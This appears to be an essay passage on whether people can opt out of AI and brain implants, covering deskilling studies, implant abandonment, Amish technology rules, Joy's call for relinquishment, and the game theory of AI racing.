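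Workers seem to have no general legal right to refuse AI. The Swiss and Belgian rules protect people who deal with public offices, and letting staff ask for non-digital ways of working is so far only a proposal by Kużelewska and colleagues. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for almost any reason, including refusing to use a tool, unless a contract, union agreement or discrimination law prevents it. Countries that require a good reason for dismissal protect workers better, though refusing a reasonable instruction about how to do the job often counts as a good reason. A worker whose disability makes the tool unusable may have a claim to another way of working, but one who merely dislikes it usually has none.

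Whether a worker can really refuse to use AI depends mostly on what else she could live on. An engineer with savings and another job offer can bear to lose her job. But if every employer in her trade comes to expect AI use, changing jobs will not help her.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A worker who has used an AI tool for years and now wants to stop, or has to, may do badly without it because she has lost the skill, never learned it, or no longer cares to make the effort. Only the loss of a skill is deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, also uses the term only for skills a person once had. Demonstrating deskilling therefore requires comparing people with their own earlier performance.

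Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

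The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, pointed out that the patients in the two periods were different. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the adenoma detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. But they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which is a harder objection to answer. If the doctors were busier that winter, the rate could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

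*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, just short of statistical significance, and detection of advanced adenomas did not change. This might mean that doctors were missing small growths but still catching serious ones, but the numbers are too small to tell.

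The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was a real change in behaviour and that it was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The second point is weaker support than it sounds, because a centre whose rate was high partly by luck would be expected to have a lower rate the next time it was measured, with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

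| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors might have got a little worse, since the data are compatible with odds of detection up to 24% lower, but probably not by as much as the Polish doctors seemed to. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14).

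Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who are used to waiting for a box on the screen may look around less, then start looking again once they know no box will come. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the system was on. If so, the Polish doctors had lost a habit of attention that they could recover fairly quickly. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case taking it away did not test them much.

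In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes the Polish result as a signal from a single study that may be confounded. That seems right, and the Polish study is so far the main field evidence that experts lose skill by using AI.

### Experiments on learning and effort

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but most last only minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Two of them used fraction problems. In the second of these, which was better designed, 585 people first took a short test without help. About half then did 11 problems with an AI assistant that could supply the answers, while the rest did them alone. Everyone then did three more problems without the assistant. People who had used the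 assistant earlier solved 71% of these, against 77% for the others. They also skipped 10%, against 7%, though that difference could easily be chance.

Skipping distinguishes not trying a problem from being unable to solve it. If the overall solve rates count skipped problems as unsolved, people who had had the assistant solved about 79% of the problems they tried, and the others about 83%. Some of the gap in the overall rates is therefore due to effort. Skipping didn't reduce anyone's pay, so an employee whose wages depended on the work might try harder.

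The drop was concentrated among the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The three groups had done about equally well on the first test. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start.

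For work, the more worrying experiment is about learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a code library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant, but they did not finish significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, they averaged 50% and the others 67%, as InfoQ (2026) reports, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Scores again depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six styles of use, and people in the three that left most of the thinking to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%. People in the other three, who asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code, averaged between 65% and 86%.

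None of these people lost a skill they already had. They missed some practice that the people without AI got. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly points out that results like these do not establish a lasting loss, and mentions another study that found no later decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on whether the person or the machine did the thinking. An assistant that holds back answers may prevent the harm, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that it is a further challenge to get people to do better afterwards than if they had never had AI.

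An experienced worker who stops using AI can therefore probably go back to working without it, perhaps after an awkward few weeks, but a newcomer who has always had AI supply the answers may never have learned how.

### Handing over judgement

People also use AI to decide what to believe and how to act, and losing the habit of deciding could matter more than losing a technical skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, used Claude models to rate each conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values.

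Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the assistant's words unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not been their own.

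The researchers also rated how far users relied on the assistant. They counted reliance as severe when a user said they could not get through the day without it. Severe reliance appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but it was less common than severe vulnerability, which appeared in one in 300.

These rates describe conversations rather than people, and they come from one product in one week. They mostly measure a potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what somebody did next. They also don't show whether a user who asks for a script could have written the message herself. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not take away anyone's control over their life. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS.

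Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to other conversations. Some of these users may have handed over decisions because the answers were pleasing, and found out only later whether the results were better. The dependence argument assumes instead that people hand over decisions because the machine's decisions bring better results.

### What would show that a way back exists

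An employer who says that staff could manage without AI should be able to demonstrate it. After the Polish study, experts quoted by The Decoder called for regular practice without AI and monitoring of doctors' performance. *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as the easiest harm to fix, at least in principle, because tests will reveal it and people can resume the old practice.

Practice alone may not be enough to keep the skill. After the AI system arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their recorded examinations without it (648 of 1,382). If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, it fell despite a lot of unaided work. So someone also has to compare the doctors' unaided results with those from before AI, and tell them when they slip. An employer who did not record how well people worked before the tool came in would have to compare them with similar workers who have never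 used it.

A team that keeps the skill to work without AI can also have too few people to do so. If AI saves 18% of the time on every task, a team without it needs 22% more hours to do the same work. The company that He and colleagues studied, where output had doubled, could need twice as many hours. It could therefore be unable to switch its AI off for a month even if all its developers still knew how to program. They would also have to maintain a large amount of AI-written code that colleagues had approved without comment.

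The best test of whether staff can still work without AI is to switch it off, much as airlines make pilots practise in a simulator for failures they may never meet. A hospital department or a software team could do this for a day every few months, with little warning, and record which work got finished, how long it took and how many mistakes there were. The test should include people who joined after the AI was introduced. If only the three oldest members of the team can finish the work, the employer will lose its fallback when they retire.

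## Refusing or removing an implant

An employer can switch its AI off for a day to see how the staff cope without it. People with a brain or eye implant cannot run this test as easily, because switching the implant off can bring back the illness it was treating, and removing it may require surgery.

### What an implant does

A *neural implant* sits in or on the nervous system and records from it, stimulates it, or does both. A deep-brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes to a small area of the brain, which can reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Most stimulators send pulses constantly. Newer ones also record the brain's activity and adjust the pulses in response (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access*).

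An implant that records brain activity can let a paralysed person use a computer. When she tries to move her hand, neurons in the part of her brain that controls movement still fire, though the signal no longer reaches her muscles. Electrodes beside those neurons detect the firing, and the implant sends the signal wirelessly to a computer. A program called a decoder has learned from her earlier attempts which firing patterns go with which movements, and it uses them to identify the movement she intended and move the cursor. Engineers call this system a brain-computer interface.

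The user can repair hardly any of this herself.

| Part | What can go wrong | Who can put it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrodes and leads | They shift, break or cause an infection | A surgeon |
| Implanted battery | It runs down | A surgeon, unless it recharges through the skin |
| Decoder or stimulation settings | They no longer suit the user's brain signals or symptoms | The maker or a specialist clinic |
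| Worn processor or charger | It breaks or gets lost | The maker, or somebody with a spare |

Someone who is unhappy with the maker of her implant will find it harder to switch companies than she would with a phone, because she needs another operation and other companies may not make a suitable implant.

### Who has implants at the end of 2026

According to Drew's *Abandoned*, hundreds of thousands of people use established implants every day. These include spinal-cord stimulators for chronic pain (on sale since 1968), cochlear implants for hearing, and deep-brain stimulators.

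Brain-computer interfaces are much rarer. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis. A pivotal trial is a late one, meant to supply the evidence for approval, and the implant is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel, had implanted ten people by 2025. In August 2026 the FDA allowed trial participants with an implant from Paradromics, a third American company, to connect it to their own laptops and phones (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*).

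China went further in March 2026, when its regulator approved NEO, an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. Dhawan (2026), in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, describes it as the first invasive interface for movement that any country has cleared for routine use. NEO's eight sensors rest on the membrane around the brain, and it drives an air-powered glove that closes the wearer's hand. People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* reports "dozens" of operations and better grip in all the trial participants, but not how large the improvements were. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and its account relies on the developers and doctors involved.

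Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) compiles more of the company's own published figures. Neuralink measures control in bits per second. Picking one of 256 equally likely squares on a screen every second, without mistakes, is about 8 bits per second. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, and several participants have reached that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by linking ten letters to ten imagined fingers. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with an earlier, wired interface reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second.

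Some electrode threads pulled back from the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, leaving 10% to 15% of the electrodes working. In the second patient, 39% worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says it then changed its methods, that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm. The pivotal trial should test those claims better.

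All of these devices aim to restore or replace a lost function. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of device control and speech for people with severe impairments, and a vision study that has not started. Silverman notes that the implant does not cure paralysis or bring back movement, sensation or natural speech. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think faster, remember more or understand better, and no implant can load knowledge into a brain.

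Arbaugh's implant moves a cursor. If he uses a chatbot, it runs on a computer outside his head, as it does for everyone else. Vance suggests otherwise in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh, writing that other people talk to AI through chat windows while Arbaugh would have it fused into his brain. The implant has changed his life, because before it he worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth. A healthy person can already use a mouse, so would have less to gain.

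### Second Sight

The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, gave limited vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor on the user's belt, which turned them into instructions. A coil in the glasses passed these to the implant, whose 60 electrodes stimulated the retina. Users saw patches of light and dark in a narrow field. Some could make out a singer on a stage or the stripes of a crossing, according to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*.

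European regulators approved the device in 2011, and the FDA approved it in 2013. In an early trial with 30 people, participants were better at locating objects and getting around with the device than without it, but 12 of them had a serious complication within five years. *An update on visual prosthesis* reports that many of those complications responded to ordinary treatment.

Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019. In March 2020 it laid off 80 of its 108 employees and stopped offering upgrades, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. Ross Doerr had received his implant the year before and had seen the lights on Christmas trees with it. He had just learned that he was due for a software upgrade when he called his vision therapist, who told him she had lost her job and he would not get the upgrade. "It is fantastic technology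 and a lousy company," he said, in an extract that Science Friday published.

More than 350 people had Second Sight's implants. Any implant can fail. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when, as she was changing trains in a New York subway station, she heard three beeps and her vision disappeared, according to an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2022). After 2020, users whose implants failed had almost nobody to ask for help. One man whose processor shattered that November had to appeal to other people to find a refurbished one. Fierce Biotech reports that Second Sight told IEEE Spectrum it had a limited number of spare external parts and still gave doctors "virtual support".

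Users could leave the implant in until it stopped working or have it removed. A dead implant could interfere with an MRI scan, and removing it could be painful or expensive, according to Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022). The implant's maker, Second Sight, merged with Nano Precision Medical instead of closing, and work continued on a different implant. So a maker can stay in business and still abandon the people who use its older product.

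### NeuroVista

The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes Rita Leggett, an Australian born in 1961 who had lived with epilepsy for most of her life. Her seizures came about once a week, without warning, and no drug stopped them. During one, she fell down a flight of stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. She could not drive or swim.

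In November 2010 a surgeon in Melbourne laid a strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of a woman's brain and ran wires from it to a transmitter in her chest. She was the fourteenth of fifteen people in the first human trial of a seizure-warning system from NeuroVista, a Seattle company. The device recorded her brain activity, and computers identified the patterns that preceded her seizures. A handheld unit then showed a red light when a seizure was likely. She got her first warning at the hairdresser's and had time to get home to bed. Later she took medication whenever the light came on, and by her account she had no more seizures.

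NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending 70 million dollars on the technology and the trial. Leggett wanted to keep the device, and the researchers let her keep it as long as they could. But no company would be left to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the wound became infected, so surgeons removed the device. Nobody offered her counselling. When the reporter asked about it six years later, she wept and said, "We became one."

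Hannah Galvin, who joined the same trial at 22, hated the device almost at once. Its predictions were correct, but it flashed constantly because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed, felt that nobody at the company took her complaints seriously, and was enormously relieved when the device was removed.

Most of the other interviewees' reactions fell between those of the two women. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control, one ignored it, and one felt that she had lost control. Six interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is, and the device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. *How I became myself after merging with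 a computer* (2023), a later report on a single participant, followed her for six years and found lasting psychological harm after the device's removal. It suggests that the removal may have infringed her rights.

### Refusing, removing and keeping

Leggett and Galvin both agreed to have the implant, and both lost it. They wanted such different things afterwards that a single right to "opt out" could not have served them both.

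Ordinary medical consent effectively protects the freedom to refuse an implant in the first place, at least against force. Whether refusing is a real choice depends on the alternatives. For someone with dangerous seizures that no drug controls, these may be very bad, though because of the illness rather than the machine.

The freedom to have an implant removed matters to people like Galvin, but removal requires a surgeon. According to *The ethics of explantation*, doctors face a conflict when removal would harm the patient, because patients may end a treatment but surgeons should not perform a harmful operation. The extreme case is a patient who asks to have a total artificial heart removed, which would kill him. Such requests appear rare. Cost and the risk of a second operation are more common obstacles.

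Removal also doesn't always return people to where they started. Foulkes and colleagues point out that when deep-brain stimulation stops, symptoms can come back worse than before treatment. A person who could bear her illness before the implant may be unable to bear the symptoms that return, and so depend on a device she could once have refused.

The freedom to keep an implant is the hardest to protect. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* argues that if an implant helps to make up a person's mind, as some philosophers of mind would allow, then the right to mental integrity could protect the device too. That might stop someone from taking the implant away, but it would not require anyone to supply a battery. Users of the Argus II lost their vision when it broke, even though nobody had taken it from them. Leggett needed a company to support her device as well as permission to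 keep it, because without that support it could have become dangerous to her.

US courts have so far given little help to people in her position. Foulkes and colleagues find that the courts recognise no general right to an experimental treatment and usually reject claims against a trial's sponsor for care after the trial. Insurers often refuse to pay because the device is experimental. Participants almost always lose maintenance and care when the trial ends, even though the device was meant to stay in for life.

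The problem has become common enough that Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues coined the word "neuroabandonment" for it in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*.

### Would people without implants fall behind?

Some technologists think healthy people will eventually have to get implants to keep up with those who have them. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, began experimenting on himself in 1998 with a chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights. In 2002 surgeons attached 100 electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and he used them to move a robotic hand. The surgeons took the electrodes out about three months later. Warwick expected people who stayed merely human to become a kind of subspecies. Musk argues that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a faster link between brain and computer would let them keep up. Human–AI symbiosis is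 one of his declared aims for Neuralink, according to *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*.

The argument leaves out that refusing an implant puts people at a disadvantage only if the implant does something valuable that a device outside the body cannot do nearly as well. Warwick's first chip opened doors, but a plastic card does that too, and nobody who carried a card fell behind him.

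Suppose it does so by letting people give computers instructions faster. If a worker spends a fraction *f* of her time typing, pointing and dictating, and an implant makes that part *k* times faster, her total time falls by a fraction *s* = *f*(1 − 1/*k*). As with AI tools, an equally good worker who refuses and is paid by the task then earns (1 − *s*) times as much per hour.

| Share of working time spent giving instructions | Refuser's relative earnings if the implant is twice as fast | Refuser's relative earnings if it takes no time at all |
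| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

Even an infinitely fast implant could save only the time people spend giving instructions. By Neuralink's own figures, the best users of its implant roughly match the speed of a mouse, so *k* is about 1 for pointing. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an implant that produces text at 40 would have to become almost four times faster to match a good voice interface. Its benefits would also have to justify the risk of brain surgery.

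Better AI weakens the case for faster input. When a program can work for hours on one instruction, a person spends a smaller share of the day giving instructions, so the top row of the table becomes the relevant one. Someone who needs ten minutes to understand a machine's proposal gains very little from approving it a second sooner, so faster input would do little to address Musk's worry that people will be too slow for the machines.

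An implant that improved thinking itself would be harder to refuse. If it halved the time every part of a job took, the price of the work could fall, as it could with AI tools, and someone who refused might earn half as much per hour as before. Employers could also require the implant, or banks and offices could stop supporting screens and keyboards. It is hard to imagine them dropping screens and keyboards while only a few dozen people have interfaces of this kind and billions have telephones.

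Danny Hillis's answer to Joy, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, doesn't need any such leap. Each generation of implants might help slightly healthier people than the last, until having one became normal. Hillis himself seemed content with the prospect. In a remark that Joy found in Kurzweil's book, he said, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". (Whether it would still be Hillis is a separate question.)

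The medical record only partly supports him. Spinal-cord stimulators have been on sale for more than half a century and cochlear implants for decades, and neither has spread to people without pain or hearing loss. Surgery is worth the risk to someone who is ill, but the healthier people are, the less reason they have to take that risk. If implants became as safe and cheap as contact lenses, this evidence would be much weaker.

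NeuroVista also shows that people don't always get used to a device. One of the six participants whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed said it was "like an alien at first" but that she gradually grew into it. Galvin never got used to hers. Leggett did, which is why losing it was so hard for her.

### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, brought a case against the American company Emotiv, which had stored his data from a headset that reads brain waves. In August 2023 the Supreme Court applied the amendment, ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the product. The ruling gave the amendment some force, but it doesn't settle what a maker owes to somebody who, unlike Girardi, can't take the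 device off.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. The recommendation is not legally binding in a country until that country writes it into law.

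Several US states have laws against compulsory microchip implants, which they passed with identification tags in mind. Wisconsin's 2006 law forbids anyone to require another person to have a microchip implanted, with a fine of up to $10,000 for each day of the violation. California's law also forbids people to make a job or promotion depend on having an identification device under the skin. It is less clear whether a law about identification devices would cover an implant meant to make someone work faster.

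Wisconsin also shows the limits of such laws. In 2017 Three Square Market, a technology company there, offered its staff a chip in the hand that would open doors and pay for snacks. About 50 accepted. Participation was voluntary, so the company broke no law, and those who declined could keep using a card and cash. If the chip had doubled its wearers' output, the same law would still have let the company offer it and pay by results. A ban on compulsion doesn't protect people who decline an implant from having to compete with those who accept. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* proposes preventing that competition by reserving neural implants for medical use until researchers understand their effects on the mind. Such a restriction would be easier to introduce now, while no healthy person has one to give up.

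None of these rules would have let Leggett keep her device or given an Argus user a new processor. Research funders, industry policies and international ethics guidance increasingly expect sponsors to plan for care after a trial and to tell participants what they will get, as Foulkes and colleagues note. But a plan does little for patients if the company that made it has run out of money. A regulator could require the sponsor, before the first operation, to put enough money for batteries, programming and removal into a separate fund, and to leave its software and designs with someone who could pass them to another manufacturer. The cost per patient would be high because the fixed costs of making spare parts for 350 eyes, like those of running a public counter for 500 users, are shared among few people.

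## Withdrawal by communities, companies and countries

Giving up a machine is usually easier for people who do it together. If a woman's friends give up their phones when she does, they all have to find another way to arrange their evenings, so she isn't left out. But a group has to hold its members to the decision and survive alongside people who keep using the machine.

### How an Amish congregation decides

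The Amish, a Protestant people of Swiss and German descent, have done this for generations. They number about 400,000, nearly all in the United States and Canada. No central body makes rules for them. Each congregation of the Old Order, the largest branch, keeps its own rules, called the *Ordnung*. These congregations have roughly 20 to 40 families each, living close enough to visit each other by horse and buggy. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to go over the rules. The bishop and ministers have the most influence, but they normally put off communion if the members seriously disagree.

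When a new device appears, a few members often start using it before anyone has ruled on it, and the others watch what happens. They care more about what the device does to the community than whether it is modern. If it takes people away from home or makes neighbours less necessary to each other, the congregation bans it or restricts its use.

The resulting rules can look inconsistent to outsiders. Most Old Order congregations forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver, because families with their own cars could work, shop and worship far apart. Many keep the telephone out of the house but allow one in a shed at the end of the lane, where several families share it. A farmer can call the vet from there but won't use it for long chats. They refuse electricity from the public grid but run workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. Mobile phones have been harder to control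 because they fit in a pocket, so neighbours cannot easily see who has one.

At least 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, by most estimates, though the share varies between settlements. Because families are large, the population doubles about every twenty years. The Amish have not died out by refusing cars, but the 85% doesn't measure how many of them have a real choice. Amish children normally leave school at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Those who leave before baptism can usually stay in touch with their families, but the church shuns members who leave afterwards. A man of 25 with no school diploma, whose family and customers are all Amish, may stay because he has no acceptable alternative, like Daisy in her desert city, while others would stay even if they had one.

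The Amish also rely a good deal on the society around them. They sell furniture and vegetables to outsiders and buy diesel, steel and cloth. They go to ordinary hospitals for surgery, often with money the congregation has collected. They pay most taxes, though Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965 because they look after their own old people. As pacifists, they depend on outsiders for police and military protection.

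A small group can therefore live with far fewer machines inside a society that keeps them. It is much less certain that the whole society could do the same, because it would have no outsiders to make its medicines or defend its borders.

### Joy's proposal

Joy wanted all of humanity to withdraw, but only from certain technologies. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics differed from earlier dangers because their products might copy themselves and because a small group with the right knowledge could misuse them. He considered building defences but rejected the idea. An "immune system" of tiny machines, for example, might attack the living world. He concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge as well as some products.

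His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. The reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. International conventions banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. The United States thought biological weapons would make it less safe, so it had good reason to give them up even if its rivals didn't. Most governments and companies expect AI to make them stronger or richer. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about twenty years. The convention had no inspectors, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, a year after Joy wrote.

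Joy acknowledged that verification would be hard, especially when forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could do military research in their own laboratories. But companies all over the world would pursue the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to look inside private firms and computer networks. Joy expected strong resistance to this loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

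That part of the essay has held up, because companies did develop the most advanced AI as a commercial product. His fear of self-copying robots has not come true so far, and no major country has relinquished AI. Narrower bans are more likely to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that leading scientists have called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", organisms built from reversed molecules that might evade immune defences. A halt is probably easier to achieve because nobody has made such bacteria yet and no large industry depends on them.

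### Brown and Duguid's reply

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that he couldn't see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. John Seely Brown was a leading scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied how people use information. They accepted that the dangers were real but thought that courts, consumers, regulators and protesters change a technology's course in ways nobody can predict from the technology itself. In 1974, for example, nuclear experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

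Genetically modified crops were their main example. In the late 1990s, supporters and opponents thought nothing could stop these crops from spreading. Within a few years, European governments had put up legal barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and the American company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Traces of StarLink, a modified maize, could lead buyers to reject whole loads of grain. The firm Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, but dealing with the contamination was costing it hundreds of millions.

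The example now supports them only in part. They quoted a supporter of the technology who had wrongly declared food biotechnology "dead". Farmers now grow modified crops on about 200 million hectares, including more than 90% of American maize and soya and most of India's cotton. Farmers in the European Union still grow very few, however, and since 2015 each member state has been able to ban them from its fields. Europe's restrictions have therefore lasted 25 years, which counts against Kaczynski's claim that no law can keep a technology out for good. But they are incomplete, since European livestock eat imported modified soya.

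Europe could manage without modified crops because its farmers had other good seed, and because an American harvest of modified maize did not threaten anyone's security. A government that feared an AI-equipped army across the border would find it much harder to abstain from AI.

Brown and Duguid were less accurate about AI. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They also thought software agents would complement people, because the agents were poor at judgement and initiative. They cited an MIT conference where robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, on a scale from zero to five, and collectively chose zero. Machines now converse fluently and write a large share of some companies' software. Brown and Duguid had warned against extending trends in a straight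 line, but they themselves assumed that AI's slow progress would continue.

Their case for social brakes doesn't depend on that forecast. They pointed out that antitrust laws and a wave of new associations followed the rapid industrial change of the late nineteenth century, and they wanted people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as into inventing machines. They also hoped Joy would be wrong because people had listened to him. But institutions take years to build. The brakes on modified crops had several growing seasons to work, while AI companies can release several new models in one season.

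### Why competitors find it hard to stop

Suppose two companies, or two countries, can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for them. In the right-hand column, racing by either party also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers both of their numbers by 2.

| What they do | No shared risk | Shared risk of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
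| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

With no shared risk, a party whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the party gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race, even if neither is greedy or reckless. Each gets 2, but would have received 3 if both had held back.

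Because of the shared risk, the best reply to a rival who holds back is now to hold back too, which gives 3, while racing gives only 2. If the rival races, it is still better to race, which gives 0, than to hold back, which gives −1. So two parties can both hold back without regretting it if they trust each other, but will both race if they don't.

How much trust each party needs in its rival depends on the size of the shared loss. Before the risk is counted, racing always gains a party 1 point. It adds the risk of disaster only if the rival holds back, since a racing rival creates that risk anyway. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back and *d* is the size of the shared loss, holding back is the better bet when *p* × *d* is greater than 1. With a loss of 2, each party must think its rival more likely than not to hold back. With a loss of 4, a chance above one in four is enough. With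 a loss of 1 or less, no amount of trust makes holding back the better bet.

Disagreement about the danger can therefore start a race. If one government puts the loss at 0.5, it will race, and its more worried rival will do better by racing too. More competitors also make restraint harder. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%.

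The example leaves out the possibility that a second racer adds to the danger. If each racer adds a risk of 2, both get −2 when both race, while a party that holds back against a racer gets −1. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does. It therefore matters whether a late entrant makes a disaster more likely or merely shares the winnings, but nobody has reliably measured this.

Verification can help even parties who fear no disaster. Suppose two rivals agree that each will hold back only as long as the other does. Each gets 3 if both keep the agreement. A cheat gets 4 if the rival doesn't notice, but 2 if the rival notices in time and races as well. If the chance of being noticed in time is *q*, the cheat can expect 4 − 2*q*, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is above one half. An Amish congregation can detect cheating easily, because a car in the yard is visible from the road.

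Competition doesn't always make people less careful. Customers may prefer a reliable product, and a firm that has to pay for the damage it causes, as Aventis did, has a reason to slow down. Such payments discourage racing most where one court or regulator has power over all the competitors, which is true of firms in one country but not of rival states.

### Gradual disempowerment

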